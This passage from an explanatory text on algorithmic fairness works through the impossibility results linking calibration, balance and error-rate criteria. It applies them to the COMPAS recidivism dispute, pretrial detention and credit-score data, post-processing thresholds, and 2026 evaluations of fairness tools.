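Each pair of averages satisfies its group's equation, and both balance conditions fail. A different calibrated score would move each group's point only along that group's line. If everyone received their group's base rate as a score, the points would be (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2). With perfect prediction, both would be at (0, 1).

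The equation can also be written as x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). The average score of negatives equals the prior odds times the amount by which the average score of positives falls short of 1. This product is 1 × 0.23 = 0.23 in group 1 and 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 in group 2. If the two groups had the same shortfall, the average score of negatives would be four times as high in group 1.

The theorem is stronger because it uses balance, which is a weaker condition than separation. A designer who aimed only for equal average scores, rather than equal distributions of scores, would still fail.

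The proof also needs less than full calibration, because it uses only each group's average score. Smola and Smola show that the conclusion still holds if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups, a result they credit to Rush Stewart and colleagues. For example, a score that averages five points too high in both groups could not satisfy the two balance conditions either. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all three conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

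The theorem also covers yes-or-no decisions if one treats them as having two scores, the share of positives among the people selected and the share among those rejected. It applies in any field. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must produce estimates that are systematically too high or too low for one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk.

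### What the proofs assume

The proof by odds assumes that the target has two values. *Classification* proves the conflict for a target with any number of values, assuming that every combination of group, score and outcome has a positive probability.

Under separation, group 1 makes up the same share of people with score r and outcome y as of everyone with outcome y. Under sufficiency, it also makes up the same share of them as of everyone with score r. So whenever r and y occur together, group 1 makes up the same share of people with score r as of people with outcome y. If every score occurs with every outcome, that share must be the same for all outcomes, so group and outcome are independent.

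The assumption is stronger than necessary. Suppose one score occurs with outcomes a and b, and another occurs with b and c. The share of group 1 is then the same for a, b and c, even though no score occurs with all three. The argument fails only if the outcomes split into blocks that have no scores in common. With two outcomes, the only possible split separates the positives from the negatives, in which case the score predicts the outcome perfectly.

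For yes-or-no decisions, *Classification* replaces the assumption with a simpler one, that the false positive rate is not zero. This condition is slightly wrong. It excludes decisions that have no false positives but reject some positives, such as the rule that admits half of those who would complete the course, and these decisions also fail sufficiency. It also includes the decision that is always wrong, which admits everyone who would not complete the course and refuses everyone who would. That decision has a false positive rate of 100%, but its error rates and predictive values are the same in both groups. The only exceptions to the conflict are a decision that is always right and one that is always wrong, which would become perfect if reversed.

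With more than two outcomes, a score can satisfy both criteria without predicting perfectly. Suppose a college records four outcomes for its students, and a score reveals only whether each applicant would finish:

| Outcome | Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes with distinction | "Finishes" | 250 | 100 |
| Finishes with a pass | "Finishes" | 250 | 100 |
| Leaves in the first month | "Leaves" | 200 | 320 |
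| Leaves later | "Leaves" | 300 | 480 |

Separation holds because the outcome alone determines the score. Sufficiency holds because, in both groups, half of those with the score "finishes" get a distinction and 40% of those with the score "leaves" go in the first month. Yet group and outcome are dependent, and a distinction and a pass get the same score. The groups differ only in how many people are in each block of outcomes, and the score identifies the block.

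Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), give an example with the same structure but eight outcomes. The target is a string of three binary digits, such as 011, and the score is the number of ones. Each digit is a one with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The groups therefore tend to have different numbers of ones, but once the number is known, every arrangement is equally likely in both groups. For example, a score of 2 is equally likely to come from 011, 101 or 110. Benger and Ligett describe such a score as a sufficient statistic, which here means that it carries as much information about the group as the outcome itself.

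These exceptions offer little practical help. The score may leave the outcome within a block uncertain, but it must identify the block without error, and the groups can differ only in how often each block occurs. If the college merged its four outcomes into "finishes" and "leaves", the score in the table would predict the outcome perfectly.

### A calibrated score with a separate decision

All of these proofs apply both criteria to the same score or the same decision. As *Classification* points out, they do not rule out using a calibrated score to make decisions with equal error rates. The training-course office could keep its calibrated score and apply the 80/20 rule to it. But an office that cared only about completion would have no reason to follow that rule, which admits some low scorers from group 2 while turning away some high scorers from group 1.

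Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, ask when a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a single cut-off for both groups. In their setting, a designer supplies scores to a decision-maker, such as a lender. If a false positive costs the lender k times as much as a false negative, the lender does best to accept everyone who scores at least k / (k + 1). Because the score is calibrated within groups, the lender gains nothing by also considering group membership. The designer can therefore influence the lender's decisions by choosing which score to supply.

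Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from applying a cut-off of c to some calibrated score if and only if, in each group, the share of positives is at least c among those accepted and below c among those rejected. The condition is necessary because people who score at least c have an average score of at least c, and calibration makes that average equal to their share of positives. The same reasoning applies to people who score below c. The condition is also sufficient, because the designer can score each person by the share of positives among people in the same group who receive the same decision.

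The 80/20 rule meets the condition for any cut-off above 20% and up to 50%. The new scores would be:

| | Admitted | Score | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 500 | 0.80 | 500 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 320 | 0.50 | 680 | 0.06 |

These scores are calibrated (the last is 40/680, or about 0.059). Admitting everyone with a score of at least 0.4 would lead to the same decisions as the 80/20 rule.

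Equal error rates give admission the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so the share of positives among those admitted is lower in group 2, which has the lower base rate. That share sets the upper limit on the cut-off. Similarly, the share of positives among those refused is higher in group 1, and it sets the lower limit.

Whether that is possible depends on how informative the features are. Reich and Vijaykumar state the requirement using each group's ROC curve, which gives the highest true positive rate available at each false positive rate. More informative features raise the curves and make more combinations of error rates possible. In the training-course example, the strongest evidence in group 1 is a high score, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. No decision with equal error rates can have a higher ratio, so at most 50% of the people it admits from group 2 would complete the course.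 An office with a cut-off of 60% could have both calibrated scores and equal error rates only by admitting nobody. Admitting nobody formally counts as a solution, because the designer can give everyone their group's base rate as a score, and nobody reaches the cut-off.

Even where an informative solution exists, it makes the scores less accurate. About 100 people in group 1 with an 80% chance of completing the course get a score of 0.20, and about 128 people in group 2 with a 5% chance get a score of 0.50. Calibration permits this because it only constrains the average outcome among people with the same score. The mean squared error of the scores rises from 0.0925 to about 0.139. Reich and Vijaykumar's method reduces this loss by searching for the most accurate calibrated score that gives the chosen error rates, which would usually have more than two values per group. But the decision-maker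 still has to rely on the new scores, and would want to ignore them if it could see the original ones.

The error rates are also equal only at certain cut-offs. If the office in the example raised its cut-off from 40% to 60%, it would still admit 500 people from group 1 but nobody from group 2. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep the error rates equal under small changes to the cut-off by allowing no scores within a chosen range around it, but this lowers accuracy further. They cannot keep them equal under every change, because equal error rates at every cut-off would amount to separation for the score, which the theorem shows is impossible.

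The new score is further from balance than the original. The average scores of positives are now 0.68 and 0.41, which widens the gap from 0.12 to 0.27. The gap for negatives also grows, from about 0.14 to 0.17. The decisions violate sufficiency, since 80% of those admitted from group 1 would complete the course but only 50% of those from group 2. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates force unequal predictive values in the decisions. Their result lets a designer combine a calibrated score with decisions that have equal error rates, but the score still lacks equal error rates and the decisions still lack equal predictive values.

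Reich and Vijaykumar tried the method on COMPAS, where it removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated, and on an invented lending problem with real survey data. In the lending problem, they used survey answers from two years earlier to predict who would pay rent, mortgage and utilities throughout 2016, and compared people who had education beyond secondary school with people who did not. The lender required about a 90% chance of repayment. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of the reliable payers in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group. Reich and Vijaykumar equalized only this true positive rate, at 72.7%, and let the false positive rates differ. The lender's average loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532, and the mean squared error of the scores rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. Equalizing the true positive rates accounted for all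 of the lender's added loss, so keeping the scores calibrated did not increase it further.

For comparison, they also removed sensitive features and used a smaller set of financial and employment data. The lender's loss was 0.591, and it approved fewer reliable payers in both groups (60.3% and 51.8%). This supports their claim that removing data can hurt both groups, but it does not isolate the effect of the sensitive features, because the smaller set left out more than half of the features.

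### When base rates are equal

If the base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three criteria, but not every score does. Separation then implies sufficiency, because the groups have equal prior odds and equal likelihood ratios, and therefore equal posterior odds. It also implies independence, because the groups have the same mix of positives and negatives. Sufficiency does not imply either of the others.

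Suppose group 2 also had 500 people who would complete the course, but the office knew less about its members. Perhaps many of them went to schools whose marks are hard to compare. The best available score divides them into 500 people with a 60% chance and 500 with a 40% chance. Group 1 keeps its scores of 0.80 and 0.05. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the average score of those who would complete the course is 0.77 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2. If the office admits everyone with a score above 0.5, the results are:

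| | Admitted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 96% | 24% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 60% | 40% |

So the score satisfies sufficiency but fails both independence and separation, even though the base rates are the same. Here the cause is unequal information, which the office may be able to fix by learning more about group 2.

It could also discard some of its information about group 1. If it mixed about 367 high scorers from group 1 with 133 low scorers from the same group, 60% of the resulting 500 people would complete the course, and so would 40% of the other 500. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, group 1 would then have the same table as group 2, and all three criteria would hold. But the scores would be less accurate for group 1 and no better for group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that unless the most accurate score happens to satisfy both balance conditions,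 every calibrated score that does satisfy them is less accurate.

When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score always satisfies calibration and both balance conditions, but a more useful score can be hard to find. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if people with the same features must receive the same score, deciding whether any informative score meets these conditions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists when the designer may assign scores partly at random.

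## Trade-offs measured in recidivism, lending and other data

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US news organization, obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the pretrial defendants to court and jail records. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some breaches of local ordinances.

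In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, every medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. The positive outcome is therefore a bad one. A false positive is a defendant with a medium or high score who did not reoffend, and a false negative is one with a low score who did. ProPublica's counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, the same numbers that Chouldechova analysed:

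| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica also cites a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, in which a different tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

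Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups (63% and 59%). It said the gaps in error rates were of "no practical use" to people who work in criminal justice. ProPublica reviewed the company's paper and stood by its own findings.

In another 2016 reply to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias, and that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for testing whether an assessment is biased. Those standards test whether the score predicts equally well, and in the same way, for each group. In their sample, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 53% and 56% of those with medium scores,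 and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. Chouldechova reports that their regression analysis found COMPAS well calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reported similar results for individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

COMPAS therefore came close to sufficiency by race but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that, among people with a high score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

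Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, which grouped medium scores with high ones. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. Flores and colleagues further objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a reason to doubt whether Broward County should have used the scales, but it does not explain the gap between the groups.

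### Why both sides had their numbers right

The two sides were reading different rates from the same table. Chouldechova's identity connects them: a group's false positive rate equals its prior odds, times (1 − PPV) / PPV, times the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. With the Broward figures, this gives:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45%
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%

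The middle factors are fairly close, which is Northpointe's point. But the prior odds of reoffending are 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, so the error rates cannot also match. The small difference in predictive value narrowed the gap in false positive rates. If 59% of those with medium or high scores had reoffended in each group, and COMPAS had still flagged 72% of Black reoffenders, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 53%.

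The identity does not determine the size of the gap in either error rate or explain why the base rates differ. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a false positive (a medium or high score) were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, they were still 1.72 times as high.

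The data also contain an error that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates of the county's assessments. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so a two-year follow-up should include only people assessed by April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied that limit only to people who had not reoffended. It therefore kept 998 reoffenders who were assessed too late, in addition to the 2,473 who belonged in the file, an excess of 40%. Correcting the error lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%.

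The correction removes only people who reoffended, so it does not change the false positive rate, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds despite its mistake. Predictive values do change, however. If the error rates for all defendants stay the same, a base rate of 36.2% implies that about 52% of those with a medium or high score reoffended, instead of 61%. The figures on which Northpointe relied, and the base rates of 51% and 39%, are probably too high.

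### What equal error rates would have taken

Chouldechova describes three ways to change the ratings of Black defendants so that two of the three rates match those of white defendants. The identity then determines the third rate:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
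| Black defendants, matching PPV and false positive rate | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, matching PPV and false negative rate | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, matching both error rates | 23% | 48% | 70% |

Suppose Northpointe adjusted COMPAS so that Black defendants had the same predictive value (0.591) and false positive rate as white defendants. The false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to about 0.7. Of the 1,901 Black defendants who reoffended, COMPAS would have given a low score to about 1,290 instead of 532. The gap in false negative rates would still be about 20 percentage points, but Black defendants would have the higher rate instead of white defendants.

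Matching the false negative rates instead would leave a 15-point gap between the false positive rates. Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to let the predictive values differ. In the last row of the table, both error rates match, but a medium or high score means a 70% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 59% for a white one. She also finds that even small differences in predictive value allow a wide range of error rates. The identity shows only which combinations are arithmetically possible. Whether a rule based on COMPAS could achieve one of them depends on how well the score separates people who reoffend from those who do not.

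### From unequal errors to unequal penalties

A wrong score matters because of what a court does with it. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a defendant with a medium or high score gets the longest sentence the guidelines allow, and a defendant with a low score gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then

(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × difference in false positive rates

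Among people who do reoffend, the formula is the same except that it uses the difference in false negative rates. If the guidelines allowed anything from no jail to 12 months, Black defendants would serve longer on average than white defendants, whether or not they reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, the averages would be 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants. Among those who did, the averages would be 8.6 and 6.3 months.

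Chouldechova then simulated sentences for the Broward defendants, using the ranges that Pennsylvania's guidelines set for charges of similar severity. She tried this rule and a smoother one, in which the sentence rises in equal steps with each point on the COMPAS scale. Under both, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same charge level and the same outcome, except at the most serious charge levels, where there were too few people to tell.

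The simulation assumes that the score alone decides where a sentence falls within the allowed range. It also assumes that everyone has the same modest criminal record, because Pennsylvania's measure of prior record could not be calculated from the data. The gaps would be smaller if judges gave the score less weight. Whether a high score harms someone also depends on how it is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and in that case a person wrongly classified as high risk (a false positive) may benefit.

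### How to impose a criterion on a finished score

An organization can make its decisions meet one of the criteria without retraining its model, by keeping the scores and changing the rule that turns them into decisions. This method is known as post-processing, and Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do it for separation. The organization needs past data on score, group and outcome to set the rule, but only each person's score and group to apply it.

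Equal selection rates are the simplest case. If the organization wants to select 30% of each group, it sets each group's threshold at the score that 30% of that group exceeds. The thresholds will usually differ between groups.

Equalizing error rates across groups starts with trying every possible threshold in each group, which traces out the group's ROC curve of true against false positive rates. Equalizing true positive rates alone then means picking a rate, such as 80%, and setting each group's threshold where its curve reaches that rate. One threshold per group is enough if the score has enough different values.

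Equalizing both error rates is harder because every group has to be at the same point on the graph. If the groups' curves cross, the organization can give each group the threshold that puts it at the crossing point. But the curves may meet only at the corners, where the rule accepts everyone or no one, or they may cross where one of the error rates is too high. The organization then has to choose a point that lies on or below every group's curve.

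To move a group from its ROC curve to a point below it, the organization uses two thresholds. It accepts everyone above the higher threshold, no one below the lower one, and people in between with a fixed probability. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is the one on the lowest curve, which belongs to the group for which the score is least informative.

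In the training-course example, a false positive rate of 20% allows a true positive rate of at most 80% in group 1 but about 83% in group 2. The 80/20 rule is therefore the best the office can do in group 1 at that false positive rate, but it requires the office to choose slightly worse than it could in group 2. The two groups' curves cross nearby, at a false positive rate of 20.8% and a true positive rate of 83.3%, where the office can choose as well as possible in both groups. It would still need lotteries at that point, but only because so many applicants have the same score.

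Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the available features and the group, the best post-processed rule performs as well as any rule that achieves separation, including one built from the full data. With a poorer score, retraining or collecting better data may help more than post-processing. *Classification* mentions the common objection that post-processing openly sets different thresholds for different groups.

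### Detention in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much such rules would reduce public safety. Using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, they trained a new model, without race as an input, to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. It ranked defendants slightly more accurately than the COMPAS score for violent crime. Each rule they compared detains 30% of defendants, about the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

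The safest rule under these assumptions is a single threshold for everyone. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so it violates independence. It also violates separation, because among people with no new violent arrest, it detains 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

They then looked for the safest rule that also met each of three criteria. For equal detention rates and for equal false positive rates, they proved that this rule sets a separate risk threshold for each group. A rule without such thresholds detains some people while releasing riskier people from the same group. Detaining the same number of the riskier people instead would produce fewer false positives, so the court could detain more of the people who would commit violent crimes without raising the false positive rate. The third criterion, equal detention rates among people with similar numbers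 of prior convictions, requires a threshold for each combination of group and record.

| Criterion | Detained people below the single threshold | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Since every rule detains the same number of people, each detained person who falls below the single threshold takes the place of someone above it. Detaining 30% of the 3,377 defendants means detaining about 1,010 people. With equal detention rates across groups, about 170 of those detained would be people the single threshold would have released, and about 170 riskier people would go free in their place.

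The 7% figure is for a rule that equalizes only false positive rates. Separation also requires equal false negative rates, and adding that requirement could not lower the figure and would probably raise it.

The estimates assume that all violent crimes are equally serious, that detention burdens every defendant equally, and that detention prevents any violent crime recorded over the two years, although most people do not wait that long for trial. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects, such as what happens to a defendant who loses a job while in jail, and fixes the share detained at 30%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervising people after release as an alternative, and a county that could pay for this might reduce both violence and disparities.

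The sample used by Corbett-Davies and colleagues may also contain too many reoffenders. They kept people who had either spent two years free without a violent arrest or been arrested for a violent crime within that time, and Barenstein found that ProPublica's file on violent reoffending had the same error as its main file. It is unclear how much this would change the percentages, because they compare rules applied to the same people.

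### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues report testing their method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. *Classification*, which uses the same Federal Reserve data, counts 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome, of whom 133,165 were white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. A positive outcome here means that the person did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

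Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of a positive outcome. A loan to someone who defaults then costs it about 4.6 times as much as it loses by turning away someone who would have paid. They compare five rules by the profit each makes:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
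| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but it equalized only the threshold. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan under the first two rules, but more likely to qualify under equal selection rates.

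Equalizing both error rates cost the lender more than twice as much as equalizing true positive rates alone. The score predicted default best for white people, but a lender that must have the same error rates in every group has to judge everyone as poorly as it judges the group for which the score works worst. The rule also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

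*Classification* repeats the comparison with a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. The most profitable rule gave the Asian group a true positive rate twice that of the Black group. With equal selection rates, the false positive rate in the Black group was more than three times that in the Asian group. A false positive is a loan to someone who then falls behind on payments, so many of the extra loans would have gone to people who could not keep up.

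These profit figures assume a simplified lender that charges everyone the same and cares only whether a borrower falls behind. The outcome measured is falling behind on any account, rather than on the new loan specifically. At the cut-off that lenders commonly used for their best rates, the chance of falling behind on some account was 18%, but the chance of default on a given new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the differences between the rules more clearly. *Classification* warns that the losses may be overstated because the data contain only totals for each score and group, so nobody could retrain the score with a criterion in mind.

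Requiring equal selection rates increases violent crime in the Broward County data and reduces profit in the credit data more than requiring the error-rate criteria tested. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the two studies measure different outcomes and start from different rules.

### Eight evaluations from 2026

Most studies of post-processing use one or two familiar data sets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests one tool in eight cases: COMPAS, incomes in US census data, law school, consumer loans, loans to farm businesses, a health survey, pupils' marks, and a collection of benchmark data sets. Two of the eight use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. The tool, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, applies the thresholds and lotteries of Hardt and colleagues. Narla used it with up to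 three kinds of model in each case, for a total of 21 pairs of model and data set.

The results looked erratic at first when the tool was set to equalize selection rates. The gap between the highest and lowest group narrowed in 9 of the 14 pairs where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been under 5 points. For one model of the COMPAS data, it grew from 54.5 to 71.4 points.

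Most of the failures came from the way Narla measured the gaps. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so the selection rate for Native Americans could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap for the same COMPAS model fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points, and the number of large gaps that narrowed rose from 9 to 13 of 14.

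The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the same records that the model had learned from. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit those records almost perfectly, so its scores look far more reliable there than they are for new people. In the pupils' data, choosing thresholds this way widened the forest's gap between girls and boys from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

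A small gap can grow, as it did for one model of the farm loans, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A tool that estimates thresholds from past data will make small errors, which may be larger than the original gap when that gap was almost zero.

The cost in accuracy varied widely, even for models with nearly the same result. Narla reports these changes after equalizing selection rates, all in percentage points:

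| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, random forest | 33.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Law school, logistic regression | 32.9 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Law school, gradient boosting | 34.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Pupils, gradient boosting | 23.7 | 21.5 | 7.6 |

In the law school data, where the models predicted who would pass the bar exam, the random forest lost one point of accuracy to achieve almost the same reduction as the other two models, which lost about 15. For COMPAS and the census data, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate. In the health survey, accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.3 points.

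The fairness criterion is not the only cause of this drop in accuracy. The original models used the standard threshold, which aims at overall accuracy, while the tool aimed at balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on positives and on negatives. When one outcome is much more common than the other, that change alone can lower overall accuracy substantially. Narla did not test balanced accuracy without the fairness criterion, so the two effects cannot be separated.

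In the consumer loan data, one model initially predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. After adjustment, the two rates were almost equal. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. An auditor who looked only at the ratio between the groups would have missed this increase.

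Narla mostly measured each gap only after imposing the criterion meant to close it, so the results rarely show how one criterion affects another. The census data are an exception. Narla set the tool to equalize error rates and also compared how often a model predicted a high income for each racial group. Before the adjustment, the model predicted a high income for Black people 0.72 times as often as for white people, and afterwards 0.83 times as often. The ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.92 for multiracial people and from 0.61 to 1.00 for American Indians.

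Here, moving towards equal error rates also moved selection rates closer together. This is consistent with the conflict between independence and separation, which only prevents both from holding exactly. Similarly, in the training-course example, switching from admitting every high scorer to the 80/20 rule narrows the gap in selection rates from 40 points to 18.

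## How much of two criteria can be kept at once

The exact theorems rule out only meeting two criteria perfectly, with gaps of zero. An organization that can accept gaps of a few percentage points may still come close to meeting two at once. How close depends on the difference in base rates, how well the decision predicts the outcome, and which two criteria the organization wants.

### What the approximate theorem leaves open

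In the approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues suppose that calibration within groups and the two balance conditions all hold to within a fraction ε. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the average scores of positives in the two groups are within 1% of each other. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

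f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

As ε goes to zero, f(ε) does too, but slowly. At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, and at 5% it is about 0.32. In the training-course example, a score that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to average at least 0.895 among people who would complete the course. At 5%, the theorem no longer restricts the score, because base rates 0.3 apart count as approximately equal. With base rates 12 points apart, as in ProPublica's COMPAS data, the theorem stops restricting the score at a tolerance of about 1.2%. We therefore learn little from the theorem about how large the violations must be at a realistic base-rate gap.

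Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, also object to using the average score of positives as the measure of good prediction. Suppose a decision selects one positive and one negative, and rejects 100 positives and one negative. It is wrong about 101 of 103 people. If each person's score is the share of positives among those who got the same decision, positives still average about 0.985, because 99% of the rejected people are positive. Under their own version of the theorem, the true positive rate, the true negative rate and both predictive values must be close to 1, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the decision is almost always wrong. This version also leaves the constants unspecified, so it gives no figure for a particular case.

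An identity that Smola and Smola derive does give figures. Let x and y again be the average scores of negatives and positives, with subscripts for the groups. For a calibrated score,

(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − y₁ + x₁) = p₂ × (y₁ − y₂) + (1 − p₂) × (x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. In the training-course example, both sides equal 0.138, and the gaps are 12 and 14.25 points. If the base rates were only 12 points apart and group 1 kept the same average scores, the weighted average of the gaps would have to be 5.5 points. The gaps are larger when the scores are less informative. If everyone's score is their group's base rate, both balance gaps equal the base-rate gap.

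### Nearly equal selection rates and error rates

Independence and separation are easier to approximate together. In the earlier identity for the selection gap, the first two terms are a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so together they cannot exceed the larger of those gaps. Smola and Smola use this to show that, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

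The left-hand side, called the predictive signal, is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect decision. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, a signal of 0.35 requires total violations of at least 0.12 × 0.35 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. The organization could have equal error rates and a 4.2-point gap in selection rates, or 2.1-point gaps in both.

COMPAS's violations were far above this minimum. Its signal was under 0.3 for both races, which made violations of about 3.5 points unavoidable, but its selection gap was 24 points and its larger error-rate gap was 21. The conflict between independence and separation therefore explains little of what ProPublica found.

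The 80/20 rule, by contrast, lies exactly on the bound, as does any rule with equal error rates. To get closer to independence, the office could refuse half of the applicants at random and apply the rule to the rest. This would halve the admission rates, to 40% for applicants who would complete the course and 10% for those who would not, and cut the selection gap from 18 points to 9. The office would then admit 280 people who would complete the course instead of 560. This method is crude, but no other rule with total violations of 9 points has a higher signal in either group.

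To find the best trade-off in real data, Smola and Smola score people with a model trained on other people's data. They then give each group its own randomly drawn threshold, as Hardt and colleagues do. A group's selection rate and error rates are averages of the rates at each threshold, weighted by the probability of drawing that threshold. Because the averages are linear in these probabilities, a linear program can find the probabilities that give the highest signal for any total violation the designer allows.

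They applied this to Adult (a standard set of US census records), COMPAS and newer census data from California. The last column of the table below is the base-rate gap times the signal.

| Data and groups | Base-rate gap | Highest signal with equal error rates | Selection gap this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, men and women | 19.9 points | 0.633 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS: reoffending, Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.306 | 4.0 points |
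| California: income, white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.636 | 5.5 points |

In every data set, the highest signal with equal error rates matched the best that any threshold could achieve in the group that was harder to predict. Separation therefore reduced the signal only in the other group, where the best possible signal was 0.730 in Adult, 0.369 in COMPAS and 0.644 in California. A rule can exceed the signal in the table only by letting error rates differ between groups.

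The rules did not keep their error rates exactly equal for new people. On test data, total violations were 1.09 times the minimum for Adult, 1.87 times for COMPAS and 1.005 times for California. The COMPAS result may be due to chance, because the test set was too small to detect even a doubling reliably. Most of the methods Smola and Smola tried for learning fair features did worse, keeping much less signal than their violations would have allowed.

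The signal gives equal weight to the two error rates. A court or lender that cares much more about one kind of mistake would face a different trade-off.

### The price of sufficiency

Sufficiency is more expensive to combine with either of the other criteria. If a decision satisfies it, both groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false omission rate (FOR). Subtracting one group's base-rate formula from the other's then gives

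selection gap = base-rate gap / (PPV − FOR)

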